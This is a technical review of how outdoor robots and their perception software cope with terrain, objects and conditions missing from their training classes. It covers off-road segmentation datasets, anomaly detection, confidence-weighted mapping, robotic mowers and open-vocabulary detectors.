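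Some terrain is absent or nearly absent from the training data. Only one video in RUGD, an American dataset from a small wheeled robot, shows much rock bed. According to the catalogue Dataset Ninja, the organisers kept that video for testing because developers can't collect enough examples of every terrain in advance. Animals are a similar problem. GOOSE puts them all in one class, and Mortimer and colleagues report no score for it, perhaps because they left out classes with fewer than 20 occurrences.

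### Four lists side by side

The table compares the label sets of the four datasets. The RUGD percentage is calculated from Dataset Ninja's figures.

| Dataset | Classes | People, vehicles and animals | Pixels in less common classes | Matter that fits no class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUGD | 24 | person, vehicle, bicycle | about 9%, outside six classes | no class for it |
| RELLIS-3D | 20 | person, vehicle | 6%, outside four classes | "void" |
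| GOOSE | 64, in 12 categories | human, vehicle and animal categories | about 10%, outside vegetation, terrain and sky | "undefined" and "outlier" |
| ORAD-3D | no total given | pedestrian, vehicle | not reported | not described |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because GOOSE's figure counts whole categories and some plants within the "vegetation" category are rare too. A robot can also often meet objects that fill a small share of pixels. Logs appear in about a third of RUGD's images but fill only about 0.6% of the pixels.

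The "void" label does not reliably flag unknown objects. Jiang and colleagues kept it as a training class for their image networks, so a network learns it from whatever the annotators did not assign to another class, much as Apollo's network learns "unknown".

Suppose a robot drives along a forest track after rain. A fallen log lies behind a puddle, a pond and tall grass border the track, and a deer stands nearby. The next table gives the closest class for each of these in each of the four lists. A dash means no named class fits. For ORAD-3D, the table uses only the labels that Min and colleagues name.

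| In the scene | RUGD | RELLIS-3D | GOOSE | ORAD-3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen log | log | log | tree trunk, debris or obstacle | – |
| Puddle | water | puddle | water | puddle |
| Pond | water | water | water | – |
| Tall grass | grass | grass | high grass | – |
| Deer | – | object or void | animal | – |

The class names are ambiguous. GOOSE's annotators could have labelled a fallen log in three ways, and only their written instructions would show which is right. *Hiking Trail Semantic Segmentation Image Dataset*, by Reed, Williams and colleagues, has an even shorter list. Its eight classes include root and rough trail, but none covers water, people or animals.

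These differences affect where the robot can go. RUGD's list gives the puddle and the pond the same code, so a planner that forbids water will stop at a puddle 2 centimetres deep, and one that allows water may drive into the pond. RELLIS-3D separates the two because most robots can cross a puddle but not deep water. However, its image networks didn't learn the distinction, scoring 71% to 74% on puddles and almost nothing on deep water.

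A developer who wants more training data can't simply combine these datasets either. RUGD's "water" class includes puddles, so the combined data would train the network to label puddles "water" in RUGD's images and "puddle" in RELLIS-3D's.

### What geometry adds and misses

A robot can use geometry to detect a log it has no class for, but it then also marks tall grass as an obstacle. Jiang and colleagues point out the same problem with bushes.

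A robot that judges terrain by shape can mistake a pond for drivable ground because the pond is flat. A smooth water surface can also reflect lidar beams away from the robot, leaving a gap in the data. In the RELLIS-3D tests, the better of two lidar networks scored 23% on puddles and 0% on deep water.

Lidar also has trouble telling one kind of ground from another, because gravel, soil and snow have similar shapes and differ mainly in texture. In the GOOSE tests, the better lidar network averaged 29% on the terrain classes, compared with 72% for DDRNet using camera images.

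A ditch is hard to detect because its near edge hides most of it. If a sensor is at height *h* and the ditch is *w* wide and begins at distance *d*, the sensor can see down the far wall to a depth of

*h* × *w* / *d*

A sensor 1 metre above flat ground can see only the top 6 centimetres of the far wall of a 60-centimetre-wide ditch from 10 metres away, however deep the ditch is. From 3 metres, it can see 20 centimetres. RUGD's camera sat less than 25 centimetres above the ground, so from 10 metres it would see at most 1.5 centimetres of the far wall, and grass along the near edge could hide that too.

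Combining class labels with 3D data helps. In one RELLIS-3D scene, bushes hid a fence that wasn't clear in the image or in a single lidar scan, but was clear when several scans were combined. In another, bushes covered a hill. A robot might be able to push through something labeled "bush", but only the 3D data showed the slope.

### A new object or familiar ground in new light?

Suppose the robot on the forest track was trained only on data from dry, sunny days. At dusk after rain, the ground ahead is darker and shinier than any in its training data, and the deer is lying on it. The deer is a semantic shift and the wet ground is a covariate shift, but a distance score may flag both.

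The robot should stop for the deer, or at least keep away from it. The wet ground is still a track, so the robot should keep classifying it as one and perhaps slow down because the grip is worse. If the robot passes 50 dark wet patches for every animal and raises an alarm for all of them, 98% of its alarms will be about wet ground. A developer who makes the alarm less sensitive to reduce these false alarms may also cause it to miss the deer.

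Researchers use "out-of-distribution" for both unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar conditions. In *Anomalies-by-Synthesis*, Jiang, Ancha and colleagues (2025) trained their software on images of mostly natural features from RUGD and RELLIS-3D, holding back classes such as vehicle, building and person that it should flag as anomalies. In *OT-Drive*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term for combinations of weather, time of day and road type that are missing from the training data. Their software should still mark drivable ground in those conditions. A system that flags everything unfamiliar would be right to flag a person in the first test but wrong to flag a wet track in the second.

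A method can also flag a known surface as an anomaly just because it is rare in the training data. *Anomalies-by-Synthesis* notes that grass is more common in that data than rock bed, and its evaluation scores weight each known class by how often it occurs. False alarms on rock bed therefore lower the method's score only slightly, though they could stop a robot that has to cross a creek.

The area something covers in the image and its height above the ground could help a robot separate these cases. A change in light usually affects the whole image, while a deer fills a compact area and rises above the ground. A puddle is also compact, but it is flat. These clues would fail for a snake on the track or a patch of sunlight on a tall bush.

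### Why traversability does not belong to a class

Traversability is whether, and how easily, a robot can drive over a patch of ground. It depends on the robot as well as the ground. RUGD's robot is 39 centimetres high, so grass half a metre tall would cover it completely, while the Touareg that recorded GOOSE could probably drive through. ORAD-3D used a Mazda saloon car, and a "safe road" for a saloon may be too narrow for a tractor.

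It also depends on slope and weather. Ignoring momentum, a robot that drives all its wheels can climb a slope of angle *θ* only if

tan *θ* < *μ*

where *μ* is the friction between the wheels and the ground. For a slope of 15 degrees, tan *θ* is 0.27. If dry grass has a *μ* of 0.5 and wet grass 0.2, the robot can climb the slope in the morning but not after a shower. The class is "grass" both times.

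Some datasets build drivability into their class lists. OFFSED, a small German dataset that includes the surroundings of excavators and tractors, has separate classes for "drivable dirt" and "nondrivable dirt", according to Dataset Ninja. TAS500, another off-road dataset, splits common objects into finer classes where a vehicle might need to plan differently, according to the same catalogue. These labels suit the vehicle the annotators had in mind, but a lighter or heavier one may need new labels.

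Other researchers merge existing classes by how easy they are to drive on, as *GANav* (2021) did. *A Cross-Scale Decoder with Token Refinement for Off-Road Semantic Segmentation* (2026) sorts the labels of RUGD and RELLIS-3D into six groups: smooth, rough, bumpy, forbidden, obstacle and background. Grass is "rough" at any height. Bushes and water are "forbidden", although Jiang and colleagues use bushes as their example of something a large robot may be able to cross.

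Merging classes into groups gives higher scores. *Terrain-Enhanced Resolution-aware Refinement Attention for Off-Road Segmentation* (2025) reports an average IoU of 90% on RUGD and 74% on RELLIS-3D with such groups. But high scores on the easy groups can hide low scores on the dangerous ones. OCRNet, one of the older networks in the 2026 comparison, labeled 87% of RELLIS-3D's pixels correctly, yet its IoU was 60% for "forbidden" ground and 28% for "bumpy" ground.

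### The case for keeping classes

A developer could drop the classes and train a network to mark each pixel as drivable or not, as *OT-Drive* does. This would avoid many disagreements about what counts as a bush, but the robot would lose information it needs.

Some ground is easy to drive over but off limits, such as a bed of young lettuce. A "crops" class, like the one in GOOSE, lets the farmer set a rule that keeps the robot off it. Classes also help when objects have similar shapes, because a robot may be able to drive over a clump of grass but need to go around a rock of the same size.

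Labels can be reused for different robots if they record the class of terrain and not whether a robot can cross it. The network can label an area "high grass", and each robot can have its own table of what it can cross, adjusted for slope and rain. *Excavating in the Wild* (2024) adds data from two more robot platforms to GOOSE and keeps the same class hierarchy. If the labels had been "drivable" and "not drivable", annotators might have had to judge the ground again for each robot.

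The strongest reason is that people and animals may be on that ground. A map that records only where a robot can drive marks both a hedge and a person lying in the grass as places to avoid. The robot can safely pass 10 centimetres from the hedge, but not that close to the person.

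## How have outdoor robots coped with things outside their classes?

If a robot's software has learned only dirt, grass and trees, a person lying beside a forest track is an unknown object. Several teams have built software for outdoor robots to detect such objects, or to recognise a track in weather missing from the training data. Most of the tests used recorded images, so they don't show how a robot would behave if it acted on the results.

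### Redrawing the scene without the unfamiliar part

In *Anomalies-by-Synthesis*, Jiang and colleagues use a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image in small steps. They trained it on off-road photographs without people, vehicles or buildings. When it redraws a photograph of a truck on a dirt track, it should produce the same track without the truck. The software then compares the two images and marks what changed.

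In training, the software adds noise to each photograph, and the network learns to predict that noise so that it can remove it. It gets no examples of anomalies. Left to itself, the trained model would generate an unrelated forest, so the software favours new images with a high value of

*p*(new image) × exp(−*λ* × squared difference from the photograph)

Here *p* is how likely the image is under the training data, and *λ* sets how closely the new image must match the photograph. Suppose an image with the truck has a *p* of 0.0001 and a similarity of 1, while one with dirt in its place has a *p* of 0.01 and a similarity of 0.4. The products are 0.0001 and 0.004, so the version without the truck is 40 times as likely. Redrawing the grass would lower the similarity without making the scene more likely, so the grass mostly stays. If *λ* is too high, the truck stays too, and if it is too low,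 the whole scene changes.

The software applies this preference at every step of noise removal. The early images are mostly noise, so comparing them directly with the photograph would be misleading. Instead, the model predicts the finished image, and the software compares that prediction with the photograph.

Finding the changes is harder than subtracting one image from the other. The diffusion model slightly alters pixels everywhere, which would cause false alarms across the image, and replacing a brown truck with brown mud may hardly change the colours. The software therefore uses CLIP to compute a feature vector for each part of both images. It scores each pixel by the cosine distance between its two vectors, *a* and *b*:

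score = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The score is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. CLIP produces only one vector for each block of 16 by 16 pixels, so a second network can sharpen its features to full resolution. Finally, the Segment Anything Model divides the photograph into segments, and each segment gets the average score of its pixels.

### How well the redrawing worked

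In their test on RUGD, Jiang and colleagues treated 16 classes as normal and held back eight: vehicle, building, person, bicycle, bridge, picnic table, water, and a class for containers and other objects. The table gives AUPRC, the pixel score, followed by an F1 score adjusted so that large objects don't dominate, both in per cent.

| Method | RUGD | RELLIS-3D |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawing, comparing colours | 30.2 / 59.1 | 14.4 / 48.2 |
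| Distance to nearest training features | 70.5 / 62.9 | 53.6 / 49.8 |
| Normalising flow (a model of how likely each feature is) | 61.6 / 59.6 | 54.1 / 54.5 |
| Redrawing, sharpened features | 70.9 / 59.9 | 56.8 / 54.0 |
| Redrawing, coarse features | 72.4 / 85.8 | 47.5 / 54.9 |

No single version of Jiang and colleagues' method beats all the alternatives, though they report that the method does. The version with coarse features is clearly best on RUGD, but its pixel score on RELLIS-3D is lower than those of both simpler methods. The version with sharpened features has a higher pixel score than both on each dataset, but by only 0.4 points on RUGD, and its F1 score is lower than that of one of them on each dataset.

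The method also measures how unfamiliar something is, not how dangerous it is. Logs and rocks were among the normal classes for RUGD, so the software would probably not mark a log across the track. Water was among the held-back classes, so the software would probably mark even a shallow puddle.

Redrawing one image took about 18 seconds, long enough for a robot at walking pace to travel 25 metres. A faster way of removing the noise took 1.8 seconds, in which the robot would travel 2.5 metres, but was slightly less accurate. The team didn't run the software on a moving robot. They did try it on underwater images, where the model erased divers and turned camouflaged fish into rocks, but they couldn't score these results because the images had no labels.

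### Recognising a track in new conditions

Zhao and colleagues designed OT-Drive to find drivable ground in unfamiliar conditions. Its input is a camera image and a map of surface normals, the directions that visible surfaces face.

A model trained on images and text estimates the weather, the time of day and the type of road separately, and the software multiplies the probabilities. If the model gives snow 0.9, night 0.8 and gravel 0.7, the probability of a snowy gravel road at night is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. The software can therefore give this combination a high probability even if the training data includes snow by day and gravel at night but never all three together.

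For every combination, the software stores two reference vectors derived from text, one for drivable ground and one for everything else. It averages each one across the combinations, weighted by probability, to get two "scene anchors" for the current image. It then matches the image features to these anchors by optimal transport, which here pairs the two sets so that the total cosine distance is as small as possible.

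Suppose an image has four patches, and a first estimate is that three quarters of it is drivable. Two patches of dry track are close to the drivable anchor, and a bush is close to the non-drivable one. A wet patch is 0.50 from the drivable anchor and 0.48 from the non-drivable one, so on its own it would count as not drivable. But the software must match three patches to the drivable anchor, and it chooses the wet patch because that adds less to the total distance than choosing the bush would. The actual method can divide a patch between the anchors. It does the matching once for the camera image and once for the surface normals, then averages the results. If the first estimate is too high, the same rule could put a ditch in the drivable group.

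The team tested OT-Drive on ORAD-3D and on ORFD, an off-road dataset with 30 scenes. "Unseen" scenes had combinations of conditions absent from the training data. The table gives average IoU for known scenes, then for unseen ones.

| Method | ORFD | ORAD-3D | Trained on ORFD, tested on ORAD-3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFF-Net | 92% / 68% | 88% / 86% | 88% / 73% |
| M2F2-Net | 91% / 69% | 90% / 87% | 88% / 76% |
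| ROD | 94% / 89% | 77% / 69% | 81% / 76% |
| OT-Drive | 95% / 95% | 91% / 90% | 90% / 90% |

OT-Drive performed almost as well in unseen scenes as in familiar ones, but it was tested on only two unseen scenes in ORFD and four in ORAD-3D. These contain about 700 and 1,900 frames respectively, but frames from the same scene look much alike, so the result comes from only a few stretches of ground. Training on one dataset and testing on the other is a harder check, although Chen Min led the work on both datasets and also co-wrote OT-Drive.

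Most of the improvement came from the anchors, which raised a basic version's score on ORFD's unseen scenes from 73% to 94%. Optimal transport then added less than 0.1 points, and estimating weather, time and road type separately added 1 point. On ORAD-3D, the separate estimates added only 0.2 points, so there is only weak evidence that the software handles new combinations because of them.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that OT-Drive relies on a closed list of scenes. This list of conditions replaces a list of objects, but it can also be incomplete. For example, Min and colleagues sort ORAD-3D's weather into sun, rain, fog and snow, which leaves no category for a dust storm.

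IoU can also be high despite a small but dangerous mistake, such as marking a person lying on the ground as drivable. The tests covered changes in weather, light and road, so they provide little evidence about performance with people or animals on the track.

### A bicycle robot that rates its own labels

Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) went further in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* and had a robot use its perception software to guide its riding. The Ultra Mobility Vehicle, a two-wheeled robot that can jump and balance, rode a 969-metre mountain-bike trail in Zurich using only its onboard sensors and computers.

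The robot's camera software combines DINOv3, a pretrained image encoder, with a small network trained on labelled trail images. This network assigns one of five classes to each pixel. Each class has a weight between 0 and 1 for how suitable it is to ride on. If a pixel has a 0.7 probability of being trail, which has a weight of 1, and a 0.3 probability of being something with a weight of 0, its traversability is 0.7. Another robot can use the same network with different class weights.

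The small network also produces a confidence score. It compresses DINOv3's 384 numbers for each location to 128, then rebuilds the original 384. Rebuilding should work well for content that resembles the training images and badly for unfamiliar content. The score is the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt numbers, so the developer doesn't need examples of unknown objects.

### The test on lost cargo

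There is no standard test of unknown objects on trails, so Jenelten and colleagues used street scenes. They trained their network and two common segmentation networks on 200 of the 2,975 training images in Cityscapes. They tested all three on 1,111 Lost and Found images that contain real obstacles. The table shows the percentage of obstacle pixels that each network labelled as traversable, before any filtering by confidence.

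| Network | Three classes | 19 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle robot's network | 35% | 56% |
| DeepLabV3+ | 60% | 77% |
| SegFormer-B0 | 69% | 63% |

With three classes, the robot's network labeled more than a third of the obstacle pixels as traversable, about half the rate of the other networks. The comparison came before any filtering, so it shows that the network labels obstacles better than the others but doesn't show whether its confidence score works.

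The small training set also favours a network that keeps most of its pretrained parts fixed. In a separate test on RELLIS-3D with 20 labelled images, the robot's network scored 34% and the other two scored 24%, but the gap narrowed with more images. It might also narrow on Lost and Found if all three networks trained on the full Cityscapes dataset.

The confidence score reached a true-positive rate of 95% at a threshold of 0.72, which presumably means that 95% of the obstacle pixels scored below 0.72. The other two networks used the maximum softmax probability and reached that rate only at 1.0, the top of the scale, so a developer would have no room to adjust the threshold. Jenelten and colleagues don't report how much ordinary road also scored below 0.72, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms this threshold would cause.

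### What low confidence does on the robot

On the robot, low confidence doesn't trigger braking. It reduces the effect of a new label on the robot's map, a grid of 10-centimetre cells that records height and traversability. The software updates a cell's traversability *v* with a new observation *o*:

*v*_new = *v* + (*o* − *v*) × *c* / (*c* + *W*)

*c* is the observation's confidence, which the software also reduces with distance, and *W* is the evidence the cell has accumulated, up to a maximum of 4. Suppose a cell is marked as trail (1) with the maximum evidence, and a new camera observation has the value 0 (not trail). If *c* is 0.9, the cell's value falls to 0.82. If the pixel's confidence is below 0.5, the software ignores the observation and the cell stays at 1.

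This rule helps when the camera's view is briefly poor. On an indoor track, the robot completed 130 laps in a row, and its map stayed consistent even when fast turns swung the camera away from the track. Without the confidence weighting, wrong labels from those turns gradually corrupted the map.

The rule works less well for an unfamiliar obstacle. If the camera labels a crate "trail" with a confidence of 0.4, the software correctly ignores the label. But if the software had already marked that spot as trail from farther away, the earlier label stays. Another step fills empty cells from their neighbours, which could also hide a small crate. The lidar's height measurements should still reveal a large one.

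The robot's cut-off was 0.5, lower than the 0.72 from the street test. The networks had different training data, so the two cut-offs may not be comparable. The team didn't place unfamiliar objects on the trail, so the trail runs don't show whether 0.5 is low enough or too low.

### Falls and new leaves on the trail

The team recorded 79 runs on four days. Six of them together covered the whole trail, at an average of 3.3 metres a second, but a typical run ended after about 74 metres. Jenelten and colleagues sorted 67 failures by their main cause:

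| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Left the trail, through a control or perception error | 23 |
| Wheels slipped on dry gravel | 20 |
| Hit a narrow obstacle, such as a root or thin trunk | 14 |
| Map showed trees or tall grass blocking or narrowing the path | 10 |

Few of these failures seem to come from a missing class. The control software receives heights at points 20 centimetres apart, so it can miss a thin trunk that stands between them, whatever the trunk's label. The last group is the closest to a false alarm, because the map showed tall grass as an obstacle when the robot could have gone through it.

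The trail also changed with the season. On 8 April, the software marked 3% of the path the robot travelled as untraversable. By 24 April, the trees had new leaves, grasses were flowering and the shade was patchier, and this had risen to 12%. The median run on the lower part of the trail fell from 77 to 25 metres, and the team stopped testing after 10 runs.

They recorded new footage, retrained the small network and added the step that fills gaps in the map. On 8 May, the median run on the lower part was back to 74 metres. They made both changes before that test, so the result doesn't show how much the new training images helped.

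Retraining can be quick. For a snow field, the team went from a five-minute recording to a working network in under 15 minutes, with only 20 labelled images. The network scored an IoU of 91%, but it was tested on only four images from the same recording. A robot could adapt this way to a new season or site if somebody notices the change and labels the images. Retraining wouldn't help with something that first appears during a run, such as a deer.

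### Ground the robot has never driven on

A robot can also collect training examples by driving. Once it has crossed a patch of ground, its software can find that patch in earlier images and label it drivable, without a human annotator.

In *Do You Know the Way?* (2025), Schmid and colleagues trained an autoencoder only on the parts of images that the robot had driven over. If the autoencoder reconstructs a new patch with little error, the software treats the patch as drivable. The Wild Visual Navigation system also uses reconstruction error to detect unfamiliar areas.

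Suppose a robot has driven only on short grass, where the error is about 0.1. A gravel path and a pond both give an error of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.3, the robot avoids both, although it could easily cross the gravel. *Do You Know the Way?* criticises this approach as too conservative for that reason. The mistake can also persist, because a robot that avoids gravel never collects examples of it. Somebody could correct it by steering the robot across the path once.

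The method can also miss hazards. Grass that hides a rock may look like grass the robot has crossed safely, and so give a low error. It is also hard to collect examples of dangerous ground, since driving into a pond might destroy the robot.

The bicycle robot's software also relies on how well a network rebuilds image features. Schmid and colleagues treated a large error as a sign that the ground was unsuitable, whereas the bicycle robot's software treats it as a sign that the class label is unreliable and leaves the map unchanged. Avoiding unfamiliar ground is safer near a pond, but keeping the old map is more useful when sunlight briefly dazzles the camera.

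Learning while driving also takes time. According to Jenelten and colleagues, systems that adapt this way typically update 1.6 to 8 times a second. At 5 metres a second, the bicycle robot would travel 0.6 to 3 metres between updates. A walking robot would travel less than a metre even at the slowest update rate.

### Tractors and farm rovers

In a field, some of the objects that matter most are low or lie under the crop. *Unsupervised Memory-Enhanced Video Transformers* (2026) deals with a farm rover whose safety lidar or radar easily detects large obstacles but misses those below a certain height. The obstacles include people, animals, machinery, farm waste and fallen branches. They vary so much that the paper defines an obstacle as a deviation from the normal appearance of the field, rather than relying on a detector such as YOLO trained on pictures of obstacles.

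This approach seems to suit a field better than a forest trail, because crop rows look much the same for long distances. But as the crop grows, a developer would have to keep updating what counts as normal, without including the branches and rubbish that the rover should avoid.

Other farm systems use camera and lidar data to predict whether something will go wrong along a planned path. According to *Do You Know the Way?*, developers haven't used these predictions directly for navigation, because checking many possible paths takes too much computing. A system that checks only one path can signal the robot to stop but can't identify another path to take.

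*Autonomous Agricultural Tractor* (2026) describes a rice-paddy tractor that uses a fixed-class detector only to tell weeds from rice. The tractor follows crop rows with lidar and kept its position through a 20-second loss of satellite signal. On images from other datasets, only about one in 18 of the weed detector's boxes was right (5.6% precision), even though an IoU of 0.25 was enough for a box to count. The detector's confidence in varied field conditions was between 0.55 and 0.84, so its scores may have been too high to give much warning of these mistakes.

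The team hadn't yet fully tested the detector on new images from its own dataset, so the low precision may have come from the unfamiliar fields or from a detector that was weak everywhere. The result also doesn't show whether the tractor would stop for a person or a deer.

### Mowers and hedgehogs

A robotic mower can injure an animal without misclassifying it. In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, Rasmussen and colleagues (2021) ran 18 models of mower into dead hedgehogs. No model detected a hedgehog without touching it, and none detected the young hedgehogs at all. Some models caused extensive damage, while others consistently caused none.

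That the mowers detected hedgehogs only on contact suggests they use a bump sensor or something similar rather than a camera with a classifier. If so, adding "hedgehog" to a class list would not help. The differences in damage between mowers suggest that mechanical design matters, and a less dangerous design would also protect animals that a classifier misses.

A dead hedgehog doesn't move or give off heat, so a mower with a heat or motion sensor might do better with live hedgehogs in a garden than it did in this test. The outcome also depends on whether the animal runs away or stays put, and *Facing Danger* studied how live hedgehogs react to mowers.

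*Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* later tested 19 models and used the results to design a standard safety test. It proposes that the European standards body for electrical equipment adopt the test, which could lead to a label for hedgehog-safe mowers. The test would work for mowers with cameras as well as those with bump sensors, because it measures what happens to the animal.

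### Alarms, actions and false stops

A robot that detects something unfamiliar still needs a suitable response. *InFeR* (2025) describes software that adds such responses to a learned navigation controller, and reports tests on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot. If an obstacle suddenly appears at close range, the robot should stop, back away, then continue. If its camera images go black, it should ask a person for help, because it can't solve that problem itself.

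The software responds to unfamiliar situations, whether or not the object is familiar. The controller learned from successful demonstrations, in which the robot avoided moving obstacles while they were still some distance away. A pedestrian half a metre in front of the robot is therefore out-of-distribution, even if the training data contains many pedestrians. This could be an advantage over a class-based alarm, which might recognise the pedestrian and not go off.

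The other outdoor tests differ in what they presented to the software and what it did in response:

| Test | Unfamiliar things | Response | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | objects from held-back classes in stored images | marked pixels | accuracy of the marked areas |
| Zhao and colleagues | two and four unseen scenes in stored images | labelled the ground, with no alarm | IoU |
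| Jenelten and colleagues, street images | obstacles in 1,111 stored images | gave a confidence score | obstacle pixels called traversable |
| Jenelten and colleagues, trail | new foliage, no staged objects | gave doubtful labels less weight | distance and cause of failure |
| Rasmussen and colleagues | dead hedgehogs | none before contact | damage |

The tests on stored images could not measure false stops because no robot was driving. On the trail, the bicycle robot relied on its map when it was uncertain instead of stopping, so there were no stops caused by alarms to count.

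Too many false stops could make such an alarm unusable. At 30 images a second, an alarm that is wrong on only one image in 1,000 goes off about every 33 seconds. A rover that halts for 10 seconds each time would stand still for nearly a quarter of its working time. Requiring the alarm to persist for several images would prevent many of these stops, but wet ground that looks unfamiliar in one image will probably look unfamiliar in the next.

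## Do models that accept any text label remove the limit?

To make a camera-equipped mower recognise hedgehogs, a developer normally has to collect and label pictures of hedgehogs, then retrain the detector. With an open-vocabulary model, the developer can type "hedgehog" instead, because the model looks for whatever its text prompts name. This makes the class list much easier to extend, but the prompts are still a list, and the robot can meet objects that aren't on it.

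### How a typed word becomes a class

An open-vocabulary detector uses one network to turn regions of an image into vectors and another to turn text into vectors of the same length. Models such as CLIP learn to do this from captioned pictures. Training moves each picture's vector towards its own caption's vector and away from the vectors of other captions. Afterwards, a picture of a kangaroo and the words "a photo of a kangaroo" have similar vectors, although no annotator gave kangaroos a class number.

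The detector compares each region with every prompt, usually by cosine similarity, and labels the region with the most similar prompt. Suppose the prompts are "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "vehicle", and a region showing a kangaroo has similarities of 0.24, 0.20 and 0.18. If the detector discards matches below 0.25, it reports nothing, but with a threshold of 0.22 it reports a pedestrian. If the developer adds the prompt "kangaroo" and its similarity is 0.31, the detector reports a kangaroo at either threshold.

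Softmax can make a poor match look certain here too. CLIP multiplies the similarities by about 100 before applying softmax, so they become 24, 20 and 18, and "pedestrian" gets a probability of 0.98.

*From Open Vocabulary to Open World* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same two outcomes in open-vocabulary detectors as in ordinary ones. The detector tends to give an unknown object the name of the most similar prompt if it closely resembles one, and to ignore the object if it is very different from all of them.

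### What typing a class saves

The best argument for these models is that a developer can add a class without changing the network. An ordinary detector learns new classes by adjusting its weights, which can destroy what it learned before. Li and colleagues tested this on nuScenes, where detectors first learned types of vehicle, then pedestrians and other road users. Training PROB on the second group alone reduced its mean average precision on vehicles from 25.1 to 0.0. To avoid this, the team also had to retrain it on a tenth of the old data. YOLO-World, an open-vocabulary detector that only received new prompts, stayed at 21.8.

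The same detector, which was not trained on the LVIS dataset, reached an average precision of 35.7 on its 1,203 classes and 26.4 on the rare ones. The detector's training pictures probably included many of the same kinds of object, but no developer had to prepare a set of labels for each class.

Typing an object's name doesn't guarantee that the model will detect it well. YOLO-World scored 5.1 on the second group of nuScenes classes. Li and colleagues raised this to 15.5 by using labelled examples to adjust the prompt vectors, leaving the rest of the detector unchanged. The developer then needs labelled data again, but doesn't risk damaging the old classes. These classes are hard to detect partly because nuScenes splits objects into narrow classes with uneven numbers of examples, such as 8,361 labelled boxes for rigid buses and 265 for bendy ones.

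The developer still has to do the other work that any new class needs, such as updating the planner and testing the detector on several hundred kangaroos.

### When nobody has typed the object's name

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that open-vocabulary models still make a closed-set assumption, but about the prompts instead of the training classes. They tested each image twice, once with a prompt for every class in the dataset and once without the prompts for the classes in that image. For a picture of a zebra, the second test had no "zebra" prompt, so any class the model named was wrong.

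The test covered six classifiers, including CLIP, and used 50,000 ImageNet pictures. With a threshold that kept 95% of their correct answers, the classifiers gave a wrong name to between 53% and 69% of the pictures in the second test (calculated from the published results). Ordinary ImageNet classifiers make about as many such errors on near unknowns. Many of the unknowns in this test were also near, because ImageNet has over 100 dog breeds and removing the prompt for one breed leaves the prompts for all the others.

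These models had probably learned from many internet pictures of zebras, so a lack of training examples doesn't explain the errors. The model chooses from the prompts it is given, whatever else it has learned.

The team also ran seven open-vocabulary detectors on 4,952 COCO images and counted up to 1,485,600 wrong boxes for a single detector. That is exactly 300 per image, evidently the most boxes the software would return, and the test required no minimum confidence, so the count is less informative than it looks.

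A threshold that kept 95% of the correct boxes also left between 10 and 48 wrong ones per image. When the threshold was strict enough for 95% of the remaining boxes to be correct, the detectors kept only 16% to 49% of their correct detections. These detectors are now several years old, and newer ones find more objects. But better detection may not solve the problem, since the tested detector with the highest precision on prompted classes was the worst at separating correct boxes from wrong ones.

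### Prompts for everything else

One remedy is to add a prompt for anything not on the list. Most of the seven detectors already had one, either the word "background" or a vector of zeros. Miller and colleagues added many more, using random strings such as "braxl" and random vectors that resembled the class vectors. If one of these was the best match, the model rejected the image as unknown.

The table gives results for three of the classifiers. Its third column shows how often they still gave a picture one of the listed names when the right prompt was missing, before any confidence threshold was applied.

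| Classifier | Added prompts | Unprompted pictures given a listed name | Accuracy with the right prompt present |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 100% | 62% |
| CLIP | 2,500 random words | 70% | 57% |
| ImageBind | none | 100% | 77% |
| ImageBind | 2,500 random words | 46% | 68% |
| SigLIP | none | 100% | 76% |
| SigLIP | 2,500 random words | 52% | 69% |
| SigLIP | 2,500 random vectors | 5% | 21% |

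Random words halved ImageBind's errors but also took about 4,000 pictures away from their correct classes. With CLIP, they mostly removed errors that already had low confidence, which a confidence threshold could have caught. Some strings worked far better than others, and Miller and colleagues could not explain why.

The detectors reacted differently. With 100 random words, OV-DETR lost about 3 points of precision on the prompted classes and made far fewer errors. ViLD became worse at separating correct boxes from wrong ones. With 100 random vectors, Detic made no errors on unprompted objects, but the number of listed objects it found fell from 14,670 to 371.

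A model can miss most unknown objects even when prompted with a meaningful word such as "object" instead of "braxl". Li and colleagues prompted YOLO-World with "object" along with the names of vehicles in nuScenes, and it found only 2.1% of the unknown objects, which at that stage included the pedestrians.

One problem is that "object" describes a car as well as it describes a wheelie bin. The team therefore moved the vector for "object" away from the listed classes to get what they call a pseudo unknown embedding:

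*w*ᵤ = *w*₀ − *α* × *w̄* / |*w̄*|

Here *w*₀ is the vector for "object", *w̄* is the average vector of the listed classes, and *α* sets how far to move. Suppose each vector has two numbers, the listed classes average (1, 0) and "object" is (0.8, 0.6). With an *α* of 0.5, the new vector is (0.3, 0.6). Similarity to a typical listed object at (1, 0) falls from 0.80 to 0.45, while similarity to an unfamiliar object at (0.6, 0.8) barely changes, from 0.96 to 0.98. When the developer adds a class, the software only has to recalculate the average.

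With this vector and adjusted prompts for the listed classes, the detector found 24.5% of the unknown objects. But it also labelled 18,241 unknown objects as vehicles, up from 12,316. To correct this, Li and colleagues trained a separate check for each listed class, which rejects regions that don't resemble its training examples closely enough. With both parts, the detector found 45.5% of the unknown objects and mislabelled 1,724.

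The developer no longer has to name the unknown object, but this does not remove the limit. The robot can detect that something is there but cannot tell whether it is a pedestrian or a traffic cone, and it still misses more than half of these unknown objects.

### Familiar words in unfamiliar weather

Typing a class name doesn't help if the model can't match it to what the camera records. Zhao, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* with models that assign each pixel one of the typed names. They trained the models on seven classes, including road, person and car, then gave them up to 58 class names for images from other places, in bad weather and at roadworks.

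The models work much like the detectors. They compare every small patch of the image with every class name to make a similarity map for each name, then clean up the maps. In clear daylight, the map for "sky" covers mostly sky. In the worst conditions the team showed, it spreads over unrelated parts of the scene, and older cleanup methods can spread the errors further.

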